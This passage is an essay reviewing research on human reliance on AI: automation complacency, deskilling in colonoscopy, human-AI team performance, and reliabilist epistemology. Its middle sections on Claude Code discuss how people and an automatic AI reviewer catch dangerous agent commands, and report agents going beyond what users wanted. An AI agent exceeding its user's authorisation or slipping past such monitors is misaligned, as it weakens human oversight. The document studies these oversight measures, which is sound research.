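The finding that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time comes from only about 2,000 trials. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, wrote that it covered more than 9,500. But some of those trials offered no chatbot, the chatbot was right in about half of the rest, and people often did not consult it. They probably consulted it more often when they were stuck, so the figure doesn't show how often a wrong answer would sway somebody who already had a good one.

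The word "surrender" also implies more than the researchers measured. They counted every wrong answer a participant followed as surrender, whether the participant had worked through the explanation and found it convincing or had copied the answer without reading it. Participants who trusted AI more did follow more wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments show clearly that surrender happens, but that they are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

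### Giving up "I don't know"

People who cannot solve a puzzle can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details seldom described in writing, so the chatbot they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

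In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When the experiment was repeated with stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The percentages in both experiments cover all six questions, whether or not the person asked for advice.

Later experiments put money at stake. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In Study 2 (the third of five, after 1a and 1b), they also rated their confidence. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, it was 37.7 without the chatbot and 73.5 with it. In Study 3, the researchers dropped the confidence question, which may have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the stakes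 before every question. The table gives the results as shares of all six questions.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, nothing at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Answered correctly, nothing at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

Putting money at stake restored only a small part of people's willingness to decline to answer. It also led them to ask for advice less often, on 4.53 questions out of six instead of 5.27, and recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. With money at stake, people without the chatbot got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, losing an average of half a cent a question, while people with it got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing 6 cents. Results were similar in the final experiment, which displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now often do.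 People in that experiment declined 1% of the questions when no money was at stake and 7% when it was.

### Is it irrational to follow wrong advice?

People who accept a chatbot's wrong answer may still be reasoning well, because it is sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle and believes that a chatbot has a 90% chance, and they give different answers. If their errors are independent, the probability that the chatbot is right and she is wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. Given her beliefs, the chatbot's answer is six times as likely to be right as hers, so she should follow it. If an experimenter has secretly made the chatbot wrong half the time, the actual probabilities are 20% and 30%, and she would do better to keep her own answer. If she follows the chatbot anyway, the mistake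 comes from her false belief about its accuracy, not from poor reasoning.

Both teams created such a false belief, or at least took advantage of one. Shaw and Nave made their chatbot give wrong answers about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues made theirs do so almost always. In everyday use, people would have had better advice even on the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and two other recent models all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. They argue that sensible delegation cannot explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because their chatbot was usually wrong. That doesn't follow, because the participants had no way of knowing how bad the chatbot was. With 10 cents to win or lose, a person should answer whenever she thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence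 at about 74 out of 100. If that rating is roughly a probability, answering was the right choice given what they believed. Nobody has yet tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right and they have less reason to decline.

The unpaid participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment lost nothing on average by having access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with access got about 51%, averaged across right and wrong advice. Copying every answer would have scored about 50%. If people had behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, access would have lowered their score only if it had been right on fewer than about 36% of puzzles. When people had payment and feedback, those working alone did much better, and the chatbot had to be right on about 53% of puzzles to help. Shaw and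 Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Low stakes may again explain some of the rest. Someone who thinks one answer in ten is wrong can expect to gain at most 2 cents by checking an answer worth 20 cents, not counting the lottery.

Some of the evidence does count against people, however. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Being busy with the joystick excuses only some of this. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed right answers only 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, although anyone can check the price of a pen by adding it to the price of a notebook. With payment and feedback, the difference rose to about 35 points, so at least some people could have been more selective.

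In these experiments, people trusted good and bad chatbot answers almost equally. This poor resolution in their trust is therefore a bigger problem than too much trust in general.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two alone?

If people could tell a machine's good answers from its bad ones, a person and a machine together should do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Because the experiments scored performance differently, they measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

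The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same researchers. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People working alone identified 81% of birds correctly, and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

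Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. The hotel figures make this plausible. Someone who is right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake does barely better than chance. If her errors are independent of the AI's, the AI is right in more than two-thirds of their disagreements, and she has little basis for telling when it is wrong.

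The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options, such as whether a review is genuine. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, though there were so few results that this could be chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the loss applies mainly to that arrangement. Dividing the parts of a task between the person and the AI might work better, but only three experiments tried a division fixed in advance, which is too few to tell.

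Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They again found that people did better with AI than alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because it uses only the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments show the same pattern. In the newer set, combinations did better when people and AI did different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

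One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, which got 71% of the questions right. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they must have gained more from it than answers to copy. But GPT-4o is now an old model. If the pattern in the 2024 analysis holds, people will find it harder to improve on a stronger one, at least when they make the final decision.

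The experiments may also underrate what people could learn to do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 decisions with no practice. With feedback, people and machines together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the evidence is only suggestive. Berger and colleagues also report an objection by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that in many such experiments even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out the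 correct answer from what participants saw. Poor results in those experiments show little about human judgment.

Feedback does not always help people judge when to rely on a machine. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after each practice prediction and still turned away from the model, even though it forecast better. With feedback, participants in Shaw and Nave's study became more selective about following the chatbot. One likely reason for the difference is that they could decide puzzle by puzzle whether to follow it, using what they had learned, while Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model for all their paid predictions at once.

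## What happens to human supervision when the machine is nearly always right?

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, so an attentive user had many chances to notice its errors. The machines people use at work tend to fail much less often, and a supervisor may see nothing go wrong for weeks. The rule for deciding whether a check is worth doing assumes that the check catches a fixed share of errors. If people catch a smaller share as errors become rarer, more errors can go uncaught with a more accurate machine.

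Suppose a program gets 5% of tax forms wrong and a bookkeeper catches 60% of the errors, so 2% of forms go out wrong. A new version gets only 3% wrong, but the bookkeeper has grown used to correct forms and now catches only 10% of the errors, so 2.7% go out wrong. If she keeps catching 10%, the program's error rate has to fall below about 2.2% before fewer wrong forms go out than with the old version.

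### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervision might get harder as machines get better. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls a process and a human operator stands by. Designers automate such plants partly because they think operators are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the computer and taking over when it fails.

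Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moving a process to a new level makes a few adjustments, and the process settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a beginner again. Yet the operator takes over only when something is wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

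The operator's knowledge declines in the same way. People learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also notes that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

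Research on vigilance that Mackworth published in 1950 suggests that watching the computer is hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

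Bainbridge thought the most serious difficulty in supervising a computer was that it had been installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. It also decides faster and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. That is too strong for work whose results are easy to check. An operator who could not calculate the right valve settings can still see that a tank is overflowing. The argument applies best to fast processes whose faults stay hidden. Automation can itself hide faults, as when a controller compensates for a leak and keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate.

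Bainbridge's remedies reduce the savings from automation. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could have the computer make decisions in a way and at a pace that people can follow, even if another method is more efficient. They could also make its failures obvious. Bainbridge advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. The most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

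### Watching for failures

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people monitor a machine that usually works. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail a 24-person experiment with this design.

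In each ten-minute block, 16 faults occurred at unpredictable moments. The system normally detected a fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. For some participants, the system caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block. For others, it caught 9 in every block, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

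The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. In all 11 later blocks, people with the alternating system caught significantly more of the faults that it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant system stayed low. The alternating group caught more faults without steering worse, neglecting the fuel or responding more slowly. When the experimenters switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

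People whose constant system caught 9 faults and missed 7 every ten minutes did not watch it detectably better than people whose system caught 14 and missed 2. The experiment therefore shows that people stop watching a machine whose performance never changes, even when it is plainly unreliable, but not what happens when a machine is nearly perfect. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at 99% reliability or more, but their participants had at least 20 missed faults to find before the system went off, far more than most pilots would meet in the same time.

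When people in the 1993 study had only the gauges to watch, they detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The problem therefore seems to arise when people have other tasks as well, as most users of automation do. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it.

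### Approving what an AI agent does

Software developers now face a similar task when they supervise AI agents, programs that do multi-step work with little direction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not show that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they did not agree to everything, although people can also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

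Carefully reviewing every command would also take a lot of time. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a developer would spend almost 28 hours reading for each dangerous command. Even if she caught all of them, this would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command did more harm than losing 28 hours of work.

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

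| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused about 15% of the commands the automatic check blocked, but only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 it allowed. Using both together would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the automatic check missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

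The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles complacency, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. In any case, declining attention explains only a small part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in the session.

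Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It makes both the agent and the automatic check, and it published the study when it announced that the check would replace permission requests by default on most of its plans. It also reports that business customers who use the check produce about 25% more code submissions.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study, with no projects of their own to lose. But knowing that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers stop dangerous commands on their own computers. Still, developers would have to stop them more than six times as often as the testers did to match the automatic check.

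A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this test, so it also matters how often the automatic check blocks harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. If the newer version is similar, it did not achieve its score by blocking indiscriminately.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose whether to use the automatic check, so the two groups may have differed in experience or tasks, and because an AI model graded the harm.

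### Complacency or a better way to supervise?

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. A user can also let it work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the permission study, suggests that people move from the first way to the second as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

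Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who has to approve each action can reject it, so they seldom need to interrupt. An experienced user gives up that control but still monitors the work. If experienced users had become complacent, they would probably interrupt less.

The figures fit this reading, but they don't show that anyone became more watchful. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve every action and 21% when they approve none, and sessions are equally long. If the share of sessions without approvals rose from 20% to 40%, the average interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%, even if users behaved the same way as before within each kind of session. Anthropic itself suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points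 out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's turns uninterrupted.

Users mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than preventing harm. In Anthropic's data, they most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some interrupted because they already had what they needed.

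Interruption rates do not measure how many serious mistakes people miss, so they cannot show whether the change is complacency. The testers in the permission study approved actions one at a time, so their results do not show how well people catch mistakes when they watch and interrupt. A fair comparison would plant the same dangerous commands in both kinds of session, with experienced users working on their own projects.

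Interruption can come too late. A developer who sees that an agent has misunderstood her can stop it and restore the old code, but stopping it does not help once it has deleted the only copy of a database. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. If that share holds for an agent that takes 500 actions a day, asking for approval of only the irreversible ones would mean four requests a day. People might read four requests properly, as they seem to read plans.

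Watching and interrupting may also work better in software than elsewhere. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, whereas checking legal or medical work often takes as much expertise as doing it. Supervision seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because nobody can approve every step of a very long task.

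### Do people lose the skill to take over?

A supervisor who has stopped paying attention can start again, but lost skill takes longer to recover. The best-known recent evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers.

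*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

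| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a clear fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for cancer, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to depend on AI are less motivated and less focused without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

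But the study was observational, and other things changed when the centres began using AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas.

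In randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points on average. In Poland, however, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months before. This gives some support to the explanation that a busier schedule or a different mix of patients lowered detection, since either would have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because using it makes doctors worse when they work without it. The data can't show which explanation is right, since the rate with AI is close enough to both the earlier and later rates without it for either difference to be chance.

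Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group was reliably better or worse after using AI than before.

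The Norwegian result is less reassuring about experienced doctors than it looks. Its margin of error allows for a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI also gave these doctors no measurable benefit, so they may never have come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it is more like the complacency of Parasuraman's participants than a loss of skill.

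A Japanese study makes even a temporary effect less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a centre where half of the examination rooms had AI, so doctors kept using it throughout. Across 4,712 colonoscopies, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI. But the study was not randomised, and three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

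Bainbridge's longer-term worry was that people would never learn to work without the machine, and studies of experienced doctors cannot test that. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with and without AI and found that training with AI improved their later work. This is weak evidence because the study included only six doctors. Doctors using a colonoscopy system that marks growths also still handle the camera and inspect the bowel themselves, so they keep more practice than an operator whose computer runs the whole plant.

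### Who checks the automatic reviewer?

Automatic review solves part of the problem of inattentive supervisors, but leaves the rest to whoever evaluates the reviewer. Anthropic's check did far better than the testers, but it is another AI model that is usually right. In the company's tests, the earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Anthropic acknowledged that this version was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

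Evaluating a reviewer is in some ways easier than watching an agent. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the check misses 11% of those, a user would encounter a missed one only about once in 90,000 commands, and might not recognise it. Evaluators can insert dangerous commands themselves instead of waiting for them. In the permission study, they inserted 1,053 and the check missed 116. They can also study each miss without time pressure, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers under those conditions. Deliberate failures do less harm here than in a working plant, where they can teach operators to distrust the system.

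But planted commands mostly test for dangers that the evaluators have thought of, just as the designers Bainbridge described could automate only what they could specify. Real failures may be subtler, and users who no longer see each command are less likely to report the ones the check should have blocked. If thousands of developers rely on the same check, a danger it misses can affect all of them. Evaluators may also become complacent after months of good results. Anthropic has already automated some of their work by having an AI model grade the harm in its comparison of real sessions, and somebody has to find out whether that model grades correctly.

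Users still have to do some supervision even with the automatic reviewer. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then something unusual is happening, and the user may not have read a command for hours. She is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, who takes over the plant only when the computer can't run it.

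## Can reliance be justified when nobody can follow the machine's reasons?

An engineer who tests an automatic reviewer can count the dangerous commands it misses, but she cannot follow the calculation by which it passes or blocks each one. A sceptic may doubt that counting is enough. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, trace this doubt to Humphreys' account of opacity. In outline, the sceptical argument runs:

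1. A person is justified in believing a computer's result only if she can survey the steps that led to it, which means having access to every step and being able to check it.
2. No human can survey the steps of a large computation.
3. Therefore, no human is justified in believing the result of a large computation.

The conclusion would rule out belief in weather forecasts as well as in the output of neural networks. Durán and Formanek compare the argument to an older worry about mathematics. Nobody can check every whole number, so mathematicians prove claims about all of them using methods such as proof by induction, and a sceptic can ask what justifies those methods.

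One can resist the argument by denying its second premise. Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, blames opacity on poor software engineering, because a well-designed program consists of parts that people can check and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides detail on purpose, so that a programmer can use a part without looking inside it. Better software engineering helps even less with a neural network, because no engineer wrote its weights.

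### Reliability in place of understanding

Durán and Formanek deny the first premise. They start from process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. This theory holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. A woman who recognises her brother across the street is justified in believing it is him, though she could not list the steps her brain took to identify him. A lucky success does not make a process reliable. In Goldman's example, a good espresso today makes a good one tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable.

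Computational reliabilism holds that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, whether or not she can follow its steps.

On Goldman's theory, the woman's eyesight has to be reliable, but she needs no evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek ask more of scientists. Anyone who claims that a simulation is reliable must give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if its random starting positions are not actually random, so researchers should be able to say why they think the positions are random.

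Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. This gives little support to scepticism about computers, because a chemist who checks one thermometer against another faces the same regress. The chain also does not require anyone to follow the whole computation, so opacity alone does not undermine it.

### Four kinds of evidence, applied to AlphaFold

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It is a harder case than the simulations Durán and Formanek had in mind, because nobody can follow how its weights turn a sequence into a shape.

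Verification checks that a program carries out the calculation its designers intended, and validation checks that its results match the world. In a climate simulation, verification includes testing whether the program solves the model's equations accurately. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape with a neural network rather than by solving equations for how the protein folds, so verification can show only that the software runs the network as designed. The case for relying on it therefore rests mainly on validation. In a contest held every two years, entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so the network could not have learned the answers in training. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next-best entrant's was about 2.8.

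Robustness analysis compares models that make different assumptions to find results they share. In Durán and Formanek's example, researchers simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy twice, once with a detailed network of contacts between individuals and once with people mixing more evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the epidemic was 5–10% larger with more even mixing. The timing therefore did not depend on the assumption about mixing, but the size did. Astronomers reasoned similarly about the first images of black holes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* recounts that different imaging methods tended to produce a ring, but the bright spots on it moved from one method to another, so the astronomers trusted the ring but not the spots. Biologists can likewise compare AlphaFold's predictions with those of other networks, but agreement is weaker evidence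 here because the networks learned largely from the same public archive of protein structures and may share its gaps.

Crystallographers have used AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes to interpret X-ray data after earlier attempts had failed. This would seldom work if the predicted shapes were badly wrong. But AlphaFold often predicts almost the same shape for a protein after a mutation that makes the real protein unstable, and it cannot give one correct shape for a protein that has no fixed shape.

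Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Experts can still catch some errors, such as a predicted protein structure in which atoms overlap. Biologists also partly understand why the prediction method works. Parts of a protein that touch tend to change together as it evolves, so the sequences of related proteins contain information about shape.

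Each of these sources of evidence also needs support. The contest, for example, is good evidence only if the laboratories' structures are correct, and confidence in those rests on the physics of X-rays and on checks that crystallographers developed long before AlphaFold. Together, the evidence justifies relying on AlphaFold to predict the shapes of stable proteins like those in the tests, but not to predict what a mutation will do.

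Few users could assemble such a case themselves. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that most people have to rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards. Certifiers need to know a system's main components, the important design choices and the problems its developers expect. This information shows what kinds of error to look for, a point Schmidt and Blatt take from Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024). Reliabilism therefore requires some knowledge of what is inside the machine, but not a survey of every step.

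### From simulations to other algorithms

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general, including neural networks. He sorts the evidence of reliability into three types. Technical performance covers accuracy, testing and the handling of data. Scientific practice covers how well an algorithm's concepts and assumptions fit established knowledge. The third, which he calls the social construction of reliability, is the debate and further testing through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's results.

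Durán argues that a machine's good performance is not enough to justify believing its output. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due simply to chance patterns. Durán denies that the network's accuracy justified them in believing anyone was a criminal. The network used no knowledge about crime, and who counts as a criminal depends partly on laws.

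The test with random labels could not have ruled out a shortcut like the snow that led image classifiers to mistake huskies for wolves. If the photographs of convicted people showed fewer smiles, for example, a network that detected smiles would do well with the true labels and no better than chance with random ones, as Wu and Zhang's did. Researchers who know the subject are better able to think of what else a network might be detecting, and can then test for it.

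Durán illustrates the third type with a system from the company BenevolentAI that searches published research and data on genes, diseases and drugs. In 2020, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, including the one that causes shingles. Randomised trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients. Doctors then had direct evidence about the drug and no longer needed to trust the search system. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that opacity does not matter when people can verify a machine's output independently.

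Durán does not say how to weigh the three types of evidence when they conflict. His theory is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a case for reliance than for deciding when the case is complete.

### Which cases count?

A machine's reliability depends on which cases one counts, as with the tax program that did worse on forms with foreign income. Suppose a program predicts the shapes of 90% of proteins correctly. It is right on 97% of proteins with many known relatives, which make up four-fifths of the total, but on only 62% of those with few. It gives half of its predictions for proteins with few relatives a high confidence score, and 84% of these are right, compared with 40% of the rest. A biologist with a high-confidence prediction for a protein with few relatives could put the program's reliability at 90%, 62% or 84%, since each figure is correct for a group of cases that includes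 hers.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Always choosing the narrowest class does not solve it, because that class contains only her protein, and the program's success rate on one protein is either 100% or 0%. James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for choosing the class. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) offers a proof that Beebe's approach either fails to settle on an answer or makes "reliable" mean only "true".

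In Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), reliability depends on the conditions of use. Eyesight that is reliable on a clear day may not be reliable in fog. Likewise, if developers have tested face-recognition software only on uncovered faces, users should stop relying on it when people start wearing surgical masks. Users can rely on it again when the masks come off or the developers produce a version that works with masks.

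This gives the biologist a workable rule, though it leaves open the philosophical question of which class is the right one. She should use the features she can observe before she knows whether the prediction is right, as long as testers have enough results for proteins with those features. That makes 84% her best figure. If somebody discovers another feature that affects accuracy, she should revise that figure. Insurers and doctors face the same problem when they estimate one person's risk from a group's.

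Schmidt and Blatt argue that the class must also take account of the user, because a belief depends on both the output and how someone interprets it. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A beginner may conclude that it is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who does not know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory that looks safe on the map. The same robot could therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

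Some argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. In a standard philosophical example, a woman sees a long queue at her bank on Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. She may know this well enough to drive home and return the next day if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what she knows or only what she should do. On either view, she should check the opening hours if a mistake would be disastrous.

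### Is this answer right?

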